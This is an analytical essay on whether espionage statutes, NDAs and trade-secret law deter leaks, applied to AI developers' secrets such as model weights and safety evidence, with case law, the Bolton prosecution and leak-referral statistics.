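# Criminal secrecy laws, nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret law as deterrents to leaks

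## What a legal duty of secrecy is and how it could deter

A legal duty of secrecy is an obligation, enforceable in court, not to disclose particular information. Governments impose such duties on officials, soldiers and contractors, and companies impose them on staff and business partners. The US Espionage Act of 1917 and Britain's Official Secrets Acts make some disclosures of government secrets a crime. Private firms rely mostly on trade-secret law and nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which a person promises to keep specified information confidential. A leak is any disclosure of secret information without the holder's authorisation, no matter who receives it.

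All these laws are enforced after a leak, when the damage may be irreparable, because no penalty can make a published document secret again. Much of their value to the holder of a secret therefore depends on deterrence, which requires that people who could leak expect to regret it.

### Where the duty comes from

A criminal statute binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The legislature defines the information and the forbidden act, public prosecutors decide whom to charge, and a convicted person faces prison or a fine. The agency that lost the secret can ask prosecutors to bring a case, but it does not control the case.

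A contract binds only those who signed it, and the other party has to enforce it by suing. A court can award damages or issue an injunction (an order to stop disclosing), and it can punish anyone who defies the injunction. A contract can also provide that an employee who breaks it forfeits shares or options, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than years of salary.

Trade-secret law treats information more like property. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue anyone who wrongfully acquires, uses or discloses it, including a rival firm that never signed a nondisclosure agreement. The protection is weaker than a patent's, because anyone who works out the same thing independently may use it. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also makes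 trade-secret theft a federal crime, so the same theft can lead to both a lawsuit and a prison term.

Some of the heaviest sanctions don't require a trial. An employer can dismiss someone on much less proof than a jury would need. A government agency can withdraw a security clearance, the permission to see classified information, and many defence and intelligence jobs require one.

### Who receives the secret

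The same document can go to very different recipients, and the law treats them differently.

- **A journalist or the public.** Everyone learns the secret, including rivals and foreign governments. The source often wants publicity for the content and anonymity for themselves.
- **A competitor or new employer.** The secret stays commercially valuable because few people have it. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (2026).
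- **A foreign state.** The recipient may pay, persuade or threaten the insider, and usually tries to keep the disclosure hidden for as long as possible.
- **A regulator or legislator.** The recipient has official powers to investigate, and may itself have to keep the information confidential.

Whistleblowing, the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger by an insider, can take the first route or the last. Statutes protect some whistleblowing, depending on what the insider discloses and to whom. For example, a statute may protect an engineer who sends a test report to a regulator but not a colleague who sends the same report to a newspaper.

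### What an AI developer has to hide

The most obvious secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The weights are a large file, which a company can keep on a small number of guarded servers.

Training methods are hard to contain because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, drew on 20 experts to catalogue how such methods escape. The methods are also very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A stolen method can improve every later model, if the thief has the computers and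 engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide one working model.

Plans are another kind of secret, including which models are in training, when they will appear, and how much computing power goes to internal research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a competitor could learn about a company's research strategy, or detect a new training run long before release, just from how the company splits computing power between internal and public models. Outsiders may come to depend more on insiders for such facts. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Participants named insiders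 leaking milestones as one pressure against secrecy.

Evidence that a model is dangerous is a difficult case. It includes results of tests for deception, records of failed safeguards, and figures on how much of a model's work no human reviews. Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this could help an attacker evade the safeguards, but they also acknowledge that developers may keep it secret to avoid bad publicity or regulatory scrutiny. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. A bad test result fits the definition of a trade secret less well than a file of model weights does, but a broadly worded NDA can cover both.

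### A simple model of deterrence

Deterrence theory treats a leak as a choice. In its simplest form, a person discloses if

B > p × S

where B is the benefit of disclosing, p is the chance of punishment as the person perceives it, and S is what the punishment would cost them. B need not be money. It can be a better job, revenge, or relief from a bad conscience.

In an invented example, an engineer values leaking a document at $50,000, sees a 2% chance of punishment (p), and would pay $2 million to avoid that punishment (S). The expected cost of leaking is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000, so the engineer leaks. Doubling either p to 4% or S to $4 million raises the expected cost to $80,000, and the engineer stays quiet. But a legislature can double a maximum sentence with one vote, while catching twice as many leakers takes investigators, access logs and time.

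Both p and S have several parts. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the evidence, breaks certainty into the probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, that they then prosecute, that a court then convicts, and that it then imposes a sanction. He also points out that informal consequences, such as censure by friends and the loss of economic standing, may be far worse than the formal penalty, and that an arrest alone may trigger them.

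Suppose the invented $2 million consists of $1 million for a ruined career and $1 million for prison. Suppose also that the employer identifies one leaker in ten, and that one in five of those goes to prison. The expected cost is then $100,000 for the career (a 10% chance) plus $20,000 for prison (a 2% chance). Doubling the prison term adds $20,000, while doubling the share of leakers whom the employer identifies adds $120,000. These figures prove nothing about real leakers, but they illustrate how doubling a sentence can add little to the cost an engineer expects from leaking.

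### What criminology finds

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He gives most weight to five studies of the threat of imprisonment. A randomised trial found that people paid overdue court fines when they faced a near-certain, short spell in jail. Under California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes than among a comparable group with one, a modest difference for such a long sentence. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts and penalties apply, though in one of them the young men did perceive a higher risk of jail. Nagin infers that the first months of a possible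 sentence deter, but that adding years to an already long one has little or no further effect.

The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mostly from policing. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, rose less. The fraud finding is more relevant to secrecy law, since leaking looks much more like fraud than robbery.

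Nagin notes that the evidence for deterrence concerns the chance of getting caught, and does not show that convicting more of the people already caught deters anyone. This research has therefore hardly tested whether a justice department can deter leaks by charging a larger share of known leakers.

A later synthesis, *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), reaches a similar conclusion but describes deterrence effects as typically weak. It ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In one study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He also reports an estimate that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. If a similar threshold holds for leaks, the engineer in the example would ignore both the 2% and the 4% risk.

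Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object to ranking certainty, severity and speed, because every real punishment has some of each and most studies isolate one. More severity may have little effect when punishment is unlikely, but a larger one when it is likely. They think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters.

Deterrence also depends on how people perceive the risk of punishment, which can differ from the actual risk. Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* finds that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for conduct that matters to them. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) reports that people's rankings of the certainty, severity and speed of punishment did not match the real ones. These findings can both be true. A few well-publicised prosecutions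 might raise perceived risk far above the actual risk, at least for a while. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that worked until drivers realised how few of them the police caught.

### From street crime to professionals

This may not all carry over to cleared analysts or machine-learning researchers, but one difference favours deterrence. They have a lot to lose and can lose most of it without a conviction. A researcher whom a whole industry distrusts has no equally valuable career to fall back on, so the informal consequences that Nagin describes should weigh heavily.

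But this depends on who receives the secret. A newspaper source whom readers can identify may become unemployable, while an engineer who brings know-how to a rival may get a raise. Apple accused OpenAI of misappropriating trade secrets, and in November 2026 OpenAI countersued and said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple denies the counterclaims. Most such moves involve no theft, but they show that career incentives can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it. Lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that AI companies are now turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees.

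Research on corporate crime at least covers people in offices, but it finds little evidence that punishment deters them. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 265 studies and found few significant effects of punitive sanctions. Only regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a consistent effect, and only on individuals. Less rigorous studies tended to report more deterrence, which is a reason to doubt the positive findings. A 2021 handbook chapter with the same title concludes that new laws alone are ineffective and that fines seem to work only briefly and only when very high. The 2014 review is an imperfect guide to leaks, because it covers crimes that employees commit on the company's behalf and leaves out those with mainly personal motives, whereas a leaker usually acts against the employer.

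Studies of workplace security rules are closer in subject. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs mattered for compliance, while rewards and punishment had a relatively weak link to it. Breaking a password policy is much less serious than handing over model weights, so this is at most a hint about what deters leaks.

### Counting leaks that did not happen

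The deterrent effect of secrecy law is hard to measure because nobody records the document that an employee decided not to send. An undetected leak to a foreign state or a competitor leaves no public record either, so a year with no recorded leaks could mean that the law deterred every leak or that it deterred none. Researchers can estimate ordinary crime by asking a sample of households whether anyone has robbed them. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate crime has no such survey, and a company often cannot know that it is a victim.

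Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as counts of enforcement actions. One example is the number of leak referrals, the formal reports US agencies make to the Justice Department when classified information is disclosed. These counts leave out leaks that were never noticed or never attempted. They are also hard to interpret, because more prosecutions might discourage leaks, but more leaks also lead to more prosecutions. Nagin describes how the same problem undermined early studies of imprisonment and crime rates.

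Researchers can test deterrence better when a law changes for reasons unrelated to the number of leaks, because they can compare behaviour before and after the change, or across places. Some US states have narrowed what NDAs may cover, and economists have used these changes to study what employees then disclosed. Surveys, the remaining option, can reach people whom the law deterred, but they record what people say they would do, and someone who has leaked has good reason to lie.

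### Accidents and acts of conscience

The model assumes that people know when they are disclosing a secret and weigh the consequences, but often they do neither. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources above technical attacks, and they worried particularly about staff who reveal information in casual talk or conference presentations. Former employees may not realise that what they remember from work is proprietary. The threat of prison cannot deter someone who does not realise they are leaking. An NDA can still help a little as a reminder, and the RAND study lists it alongside exit screening and clear warnings about what departing staff may not share.

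People who act from conviction do weigh benefits against penalties, but B may be so large that no realistic p × S exceeds it. The RAND study cites two Americans who spied for foreign states, Ana Montes, whose handlers recruited her through her political views, and Robert Hanssen, who wanted money. A higher expected penalty should in principle have mattered more to Hanssen. Tyler finds that threats aimed at people's cost-benefit reasoning do little against terrorism, though he calls that literature underdeveloped, and an employee who takes safety evidence to a reporter is a very different case. His finding about ordinary compliance is more useful here. People obey rules largely because they think the authority behind them is legitimate and its procedures are fair, and threats can erode that motive. If an AI company's staff keep its secrets mostly because they think they should, the company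 risks weakening that motive by threatening them, especially if the secret is that a model is dangerous.

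## What the US Espionage Act punishes

The Espionage Act is the main criminal statute that US prosecutors use against insiders who leak government secrets. Congress passed it in 1917, when the country entered the First World War, and it is now sections 793 to 798 of Title 18 of the US Code. No single US statute makes every leak of classified information a crime. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a survey written for Congress, describes a patchwork of laws in which the charge depends on what was disclosed, by whom, to whom and for what purpose.

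Most of the Act protects national defense information, a category that overlaps with classified information. A document can qualify without being marked classified, and the marking alone does not prove that a document qualifies, although courts rarely second-guess the officials who applied it.

### The provisions used against insiders

Five provisions matter most. Each allows a fine as well as prison.

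| Section | Act | State of mind | Recipient | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d) | Someone with lawful access passes on national defense information, or keeps it after an entitled official demands it | Wilful; for information not in a document, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | Anyone not entitled to it; none needed for keeping it | 10 years |
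| 793(e) | Someone with unauthorised possession passes it on, or keeps it and fails to hand it over | Same as 793(d) | Same as 793(d) | 10 years |
| 793(f) | Someone entrusted with it lets it leave its proper place or get lost or stolen, or fails to report a known loss | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss | None needed | 10 years |
| 794 | Someone passes it to a foreign power | Intent or reason to believe it will injure the US or help a foreign nation | A foreign government, party or military force, or its agents | Life; death in some cases |
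| 798 | Someone discloses classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | Any unauthorised person, including the public | 10 years |

In some contexts, the Supreme Court has read "wilful" to require that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. This requirement rarely helps officials with security clearances, who have had training in the rules and have signed forms promising to follow them.

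Section 793(d) treats documents differently from other information. An analyst who recites a secret from memory commits a crime under it only if they have reason to believe that the secret could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the same analyst hands over a document containing the secret, prosecutors do not have to prove that reason to believe. Even for spoken disclosures it can be easy to prove, because one judge held that a trained employee's reason to believe follows largely from the information being classified.

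Prosecutors rarely use the gross negligence provision, though it could in principle deter careless disclosures, which the threat of prison does not otherwise deter. Mulligan and Elsea found one such charge since 2000, against an FBI agent who pleaded guilty to making false statements instead. Military courts have convicted at least two servicemembers under the provision, one of whom had packed classified papers into a gym bag with his personal effects when he left a job.

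Section 794 allows the death penalty only under limited conditions, such as when the disclosure led to the death of a US agent or directly concerned nuclear weapons or war plans. Section 798 covers fewer subjects than the other sections, but liability under it depends on whether the information is classified, and it expressly covers publication.

### One statute for spies and press sources

Section 793 covers both groups because it forbids disclosure to anyone "not entitled to receive" the information, whether a foreign intelligence officer, a reporter or a spouse.

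Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, tested this reading after he sent classified photographs to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He argued that Congress had meant to punish only classic spying. In 1988, the federal appeals court for Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) are based, rejected the argument. It noted that sections 793(d) and 794 name different recipients. The court reasoned that Congress had covered foreign recipients in 794, with much heavier sentences, so 793(d) had to reach other people too.

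The statute therefore distinguishes spies from press sources only in the penalty. Someone who gives a war plan to a foreign government risks life in prison or death, while someone who gives it to a newspaper risks ten years on each count.

### Why serving the public is no defence

The Espionage Act has no public interest defence, which would acquit a person whose disclosure served the public more than it harmed it. The elements of the offence don't protect such a person either. An insider who leaks proof of an illegal programme may still act wilfully and have reason to believe that a foreign nation could use the information. Prosecutors do not have to disprove a good motive, such as the wish to expose wrongdoing. Leaking on principle can even make conviction easier, because a leaker who explains in public why they broke the rules in effect admits to knowing them.

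According to Mulligan and Elsea, as of May 2023 no one had won an acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. Some defendants escaped the charges for other reasons. The case against Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo, who disclosed a classified history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, collapsed after government misconduct came to light. Prosecutors reduced the charges against Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had talked to the *Baltimore Sun*, after it emerged that much of the information was already public.

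In a 2006 ruling in the prosecution of two pro-Israel lobbyists, a judge required proof that the defendants disclosed information with a bad-faith purpose, either to harm the United States or to help a foreign government. This rule would have protected many press sources, because few have such a purpose. But the appeals court cast doubt on the requirement in 2009, and judges in two later leak cases declined to require an intent to do harm.

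In 2014, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed a statutory defence for people who reasonably believe that they are exposing serious illegality or error and who take care to limit the damage. The main objection is that each insider would decide, on partial knowledge, which secrets to disclose, and a jury could review the decision only after the secret was out. This is a real drawback, but the current rule treats exposing a crime the same as exposing a lawful operation until sentencing, when the judge can consider motive. Congress has not adopted Benkler's proposal.

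### The case against John Bolton

John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019, wrote up his working days in what he called diary entries. They included foreign military plans, covert US actions, and intelligence from human sources and intercepted communications. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, some of this material was Top Secret, and he sent it to two relatives through personal email and a messaging app. ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) identifies the relatives as his wife and daughter.

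A federal grand jury in Maryland indicted John Bolton on 16 October 2025. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Bolton* lists eight counts of transmission under 793(d) and ten of retention under 793(e). Prosecutors used 793(d) for the messages to his relatives because he had lawful access to the information as national security adviser. They used 793(e) for the documents and notes that the FBI later found at his home because he had no right to keep them.

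On 26 June 2026 Bolton pleaded guilty to count 12, one of the retention counts, and the agreement resolved the other 17. For a retention count, prosecutors need to establish that he

- had unauthorised possession of a document,
- that the document related to the national defense, and
- that he wilfully kept it and failed to hand it to an official entitled to receive it.

Espionage Act charges can be brought without a recipient, a foreign power, actual damage or publication. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The John Bolton indictment probably counts as a media leak case* notes that, according to prosecutors, none of the information in the 18 counts ended up in Bolton's 2020 memoir. The committee still counts the case as a media leak because he apparently prepared his notes for a book.

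The main dispute at a trial would probably have been whether Bolton acted wilfully. Prosecutors cited his public remarks about handling secrets and a follow-up message to his relatives that read "None of which we talk about!!!" At sentencing, his lawyer described the conduct as careless and "perhaps even reckless", and said Bolton had thought he was allowed to keep diaries. Carelessness alone would fit 793(f) better than the count to which Bolton pleaded guilty.

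Damage did affect the punishment. After Bolton left office, a hacker whom investigators link to Iran broke into his email account. Bolton reported the hack but did not tell the government that the account held national defense information.

On 4 December 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced Bolton to six months in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). The count carried up to ten years, but the plea agreement capped the sentence at five. Prosecutors asked for the full five years, and the defence asked for probation. Chuang said that exposing intelligence sources and methods could cause deaths, and he held Bolton's seniority and expertise against him. Bolton will report to prison on 8 February 2027.

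In addition to his prison sentence, Bolton agreed to pay $2.25 million, which the Justice Department calls a fine and ABC News describes as a forfeiture roughly equal to his earnings from the memoir. He also loses his federal retirement pay. In the deterrence model, the prison part of S was a twentieth of the maximum on that count, and the financial part may have hurt more. An official who judged the risk by the statute alone would have badly misjudged the balance between prison and financial loss.

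*Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon* (Gosztola, 2026) calls the prosecution retribution against a critic of the president. Gosztola points out that David Petraeus, the former CIA director, and Sandy Berger, a former national security adviser, also mishandled classified information but avoided prison, while several junior employees went to prison. The defence said that no one had previously been prosecuted over classified information for keeping a private diary. However, the Associated Press reports that the investigation began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The prosecution could still be retribution, since an investigation can start on its merits and a later administration can pursue it for other reasons.

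The dispute also affects deterrence. An FBI official said the sentence sends a message to every clearance holder. If they conclude instead that criticising the president is what puts them at risk, they may become more careful about criticism without guarding secrets any more closely.

### The vagueness and free speech objections

Critics have long argued that "relating to the national defense" is too vague a phrase for a criminal law. The leading answer is the Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, paid a civilian investigator at US Naval Intelligence for the contents of more than fifty reports, mainly on Japanese activities in the United States. The two men argued that the government's reading would allow a jury to convict someone over a harmless report on crop yields.

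The Court upheld the convictions. It accepted that national defense is a broad concept, covering the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". But the provisions at issue also required intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The justices read this as a requirement of bad faith, which they thought gave people enough warning of what was criminal.

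That answer works less well for today's press sources, whose cases usually fall under 793(d) or (e), where the "reason to believe" requirement does not apply to documents. Lower courts have partly filled the gap by requiring that the government held the information closely and that disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign nation. In Morison's case, the appeals court added that a man with his expertise in government secrecy could not claim to be confused by the statute.

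The free speech objection rests on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts normally uphold a restriction on the content of speech only if it is necessary to serve a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so. They accept national security as such an interest and give the government wide latitude with its own employees. The potential damage to national security must be more than speculative, but the government need not show that any occurred. In Morison's case, one concurring judge insisted that prosecutors prove potential damage, to avoid turning the Act into "the simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact".

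Both objections have mostly failed for cleared insiders, but the law is less settled for publishers. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, but Justice White wrote in *New York Times v. United States* that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify a ban on publication. As of 2023, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing a leak. It did charge Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who had received secrets from a leaker. He pleaded guilty in 2024, so no appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allowed the charges.

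### Whether leakers do as much harm as spies

Prosecutors have sometimes argued that a leak to the press is worse than espionage, as they did in 2011 in the case of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of disclosing an operation to the reporter James Risen. A spy usually serves one foreign government, whereas publication informs all of them. On this view, a leaker's good motive is irrelevant because it does not make an exposed source any safer.

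There are good reasons to treat leaking to the press as less serious than spying. Publication alerts the victim, so an agency that reads its secrets in a newspaper can change its codes or move a source to safety. A spy's theft can keep doing damage for years because no one knows about it. Spies collect what a foreign government wants, while a press source often selects material about official conduct, and editors may hold back operational details. The public can also benefit from a news story, but not from a secret delivery to a foreign agency.

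The strength of these replies depends on the secret. They are persuasive for a legal memo about a surveillance programme, where much of the harm may be embarrassment, but weak for an informant's name or a technical file that stays useful to others after its owner discovers the leak. Model weights are like the technical file, because the developer cannot change the copies that others already hold.

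Bolton gave his notes to his family and had no wish to help Iran, but prosecutors say Iran-linked hackers obtained secrets from his account. His case supports punishing careless handling, though it is a poor argument for treating press sources as spies, because neither a source nor an editor was responsible for the loss.

### When secrecy law could reach an AI developer

Section 793 of the Espionage Act protects documents "relating to the national defense", whoever wrote them, so it can cover a company's property as well as the government's. Most of what an AI company keeps secret is its own property, and an employee who leaks it usually risks a lawsuit or a trade-secret charge.

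Under *Gorin*, the Act could therefore cover privately held information. An AI system that helps plan military operations or find flaws in enemy software has an obvious connection to national preparedness. *Gorin* leaves it to the jury to decide whether particular information has that connection, so a developer's employee could not be sure beforehand what a jury would find.

The main limit on the Act comes from *United States v. Heine* (1945). Edmund Heine had compiled information on the US aircraft industry for Germany. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned his espionage conviction because his sources were lawfully open to anyone willing to do the work, and no public authority had asked the manufacturers to withhold anything. Later courts drew from the case the rule that information must be closely held to count as national defense information.

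A published AI paper is thus safe to pass on. It is less clear whether the Act covers unreleased model weights. A thief could not argue, under *Heine*, that the weights were lawfully available to the public. But courts have generally asked whether the government was protecting the information, and the company guards the weights, usually for commercial reasons. An official request to guard particular weights for military reasons would strengthen a prosecution considerably. Evidence that a consumer chatbot deceives its users would be a much weaker basis for a charge, because its link to military preparedness is remote.

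#### Classified contracts

A government contract removes much of this uncertainty. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produces it or has it produced. Work under a classified contract meets that test, while a company's own research does not meet it merely by being important. Staff who work under such a contract need clearances and face the same criminal provisions as officials.

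The Act also protects some private premises. Section 793(a) of the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* makes it a crime to gather defence information about places where "materials or instruments for use in time of war" are being researched or developed under a federal contract. The offence applies only if the person intends or has reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A laboratory that builds military AI for the government could be such a place.

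In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If an engineer at one of them adapts a model with classified intelligence reports, the adapted weights and the model's answers may be classified too. The general model the engineer started from remains the company's own information unless the government acquires or gains control of it. An employee who leaks ordinary safety tests of that general model does not break classification rules merely because the Pentagon is a customer.

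#### Information that is restricted from birth

Nuclear secrets fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such data is restricted even if no official has marked it. The government holds that this includes ideas private citizens work out for themselves, and lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing it carries up to life in prison if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to ten years if the person only has reason to believe the disclosure would do so.

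The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and relied on interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to private work.

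Congress has passed no similar rule for AI research, so even a dangerous new training method is not secret from birth. But under the nuclear rule, if an AI model produced a correct weapon design from public physics, the transcript might be Restricted Data as soon as it existed, and an employee who sent it to a journalist as proof of danger could be committing a serious crime. Partly because nuclear weapons information is so sensitive, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to test its models and develop a filter for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic announced in 2025.

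#### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. The order can cover an invention the government neither funded nor owns. It lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation for losses the order causes. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

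A secrecy order could in principle cover an AI technique, but only if someone has applied for a patent on it. Developers tend to keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, partly because patents require publication. Secrecy orders do not cover those methods, or internal reports about a model's behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI, because the inventions are secret.

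#### Export controls on technical data

Export controls can apply to private information even if the government has not classified it. The Commerce Department requires licences to send certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under section 793, and a fine of up to $1 million. The State Department separately controls exports of military technical data, and its rules could cover a model that a company builds specifically for a weapon.

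In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the largest future systems. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Export controls on advanced chip technology are better established, and they matter to AI companies that design their own processors.

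Export law generally exempts information that is already available to the public without restriction, so it applies mainly to private transfers. An engineer may need a licence to email controlled chip designs to a company in China, and wilfully sending them without a required licence is a crime. Telling a newspaper that a model failed its safety tests probably discloses no controlled technology.

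## How often people who leak classified information are charged

Few leaks of US government secrets lead to a criminal charge. Between 2009 and 2020, federal agencies made 649 leak referrals to the Justice Department. Over roughly the same period, prosecutors brought about 18 cases over leaks to the media, fewer than three for every hundred referrals. A leaker's risk of being charged can be much lower or much higher, depending on whose secret it is, how often they leak and what traces they leave on government computers.

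### From leak to sentence

An investigation usually begins when an agency finds its own secret in a news story. The agency then decides whether to refer the leak, and often it doesn't. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that has collected the figures for years, notes that agencies do not report disclosures that are inadvertent, insignificant or officially authorised. They also leave many other disclosures unreported. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, cites a 1978 Senate study that found agencies had referred only three of the thirty recent leaks that came to a committee's attention.

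Most referrals come from intelligence agencies. The CIA made more than 64% of them between 2007 and 2019 and the NSA made 15%, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*. The State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments also hold large amounts of defence information, but Pozen's records requests and interviews suggest that together they had made only a handful of referrals over several decades.

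The Justice Department asks the agency 11 questions, including whether the published material is true and whether the agency could declassify it for a prosecution. These questions can discourage an agency, because an investigation may indirectly confirm the story and a trial may reveal more.

Most referrals never lead to an investigation. From 2005 to 2009 the Justice Department received about 37 referrals a year, and the FBI opened only 26 investigations, or 14% of the total referred. The department told Congress that most referrals contained too little information to start from. Typically the agency had not listed everyone with authorised access to the secret, so investigators had no pool of suspects. The journalist Josh Gerstein learned from FBI records that some agencies also stopped cooperating after making a referral.

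The FBI identified suspects in 14 of the 26 investigations. That is a higher rate than the reputation of leak inquiries suggests, although the FBI may open only the cases it expects to solve. The department said prosecution was "extremely rare" even when there was a suspect.

A trial can expose more secrets, which is one obstacle to prosecution. Defendants can also threaten to reveal secrets, a tactic lawyers call graymail. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges replace secret documents with summaries or redacted versions, but prosecutors do not always consider these safe enough. The judge in the case of the NSA official Thomas Drake said the government had dismissed the indictment because it decided that disclosing the remaining classified information would harm national security. Drake accepted a plea deal and served no time in jail.

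Prosecutors can also charge a simpler offence than the leak itself, such as lying to investigators. James Cartwright, a retired Marine Corps general, pleaded guilty in October 2016 to lying to federal agents who were investigating stories, published more than four years earlier, about a covert cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. President Obama pardoned him on the day set for his sentencing. Obama also commuted the 35-year sentence of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, after she served seven years.

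Punishments for leaking have become much harsher over time, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal cases involving unauthorized disclosures to the news media*. Samuel Morison received two years in prison in 1985 for sending satellite photographs to a magazine. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received five years and three months for mailing a single report to The Intercept.

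Historically, agencies rarely made up for the lack of prosecutions by disciplining leakers themselves. Government auditors reviewed 68 leak investigations that the Defense Department ran from 1975 to 1982 and found no indication that anyone had lost a position of trust. Pozen's later interviews suggest that formal discipline remained rare in most agencies, though he saw some signs of an increase in the intelligence agencies.

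### The referral figures

The number of referrals each year was:

| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 44 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 18 | 37 | 120 | 88 | 71 | 55 |

The last figure is slightly uncertain. Mallory (2023), answering a records request on behalf of the Justice Department, gave 55 for the whole of 2020, while The Intercept had reported 55 for the first three quarters. The series ends in 2020, so it doesn't cover the leak cases of 2026.

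*Press Freedom and the Espionage Act* (Thompson, 2021) counts 18 media-leak prosecutions under the Act since 2009, compared with four from 1958 to 2008. Dividing 18 by 649 gives 2.8%.

The count of 18 is plausible. Pozen attributed eight cases to the Obama administration by late 2013, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) gives eight people charged during Trump's first term, which would leave two for Obama's last three years. The Knight First Amendment Institute also finds more Espionage Act charges against press sources under Obama and Trump than under all earlier presidents combined. But lists differ over whether to include lobbyists, courts martial and charges under other statutes. Pozen thought the usual total of eleven cases before late 2013 might be only half the true number. Doubling the count since 2009 would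 still leave the rate below 6%.

### Why a leaker's own risk is different

Dividing prosecutions by referrals overstates the chance that a leak leads to a charge, because agencies don't refer most leaks. If they still referred only one leak in ten, as in the Senate study, the chance would be closer to 0.3%.

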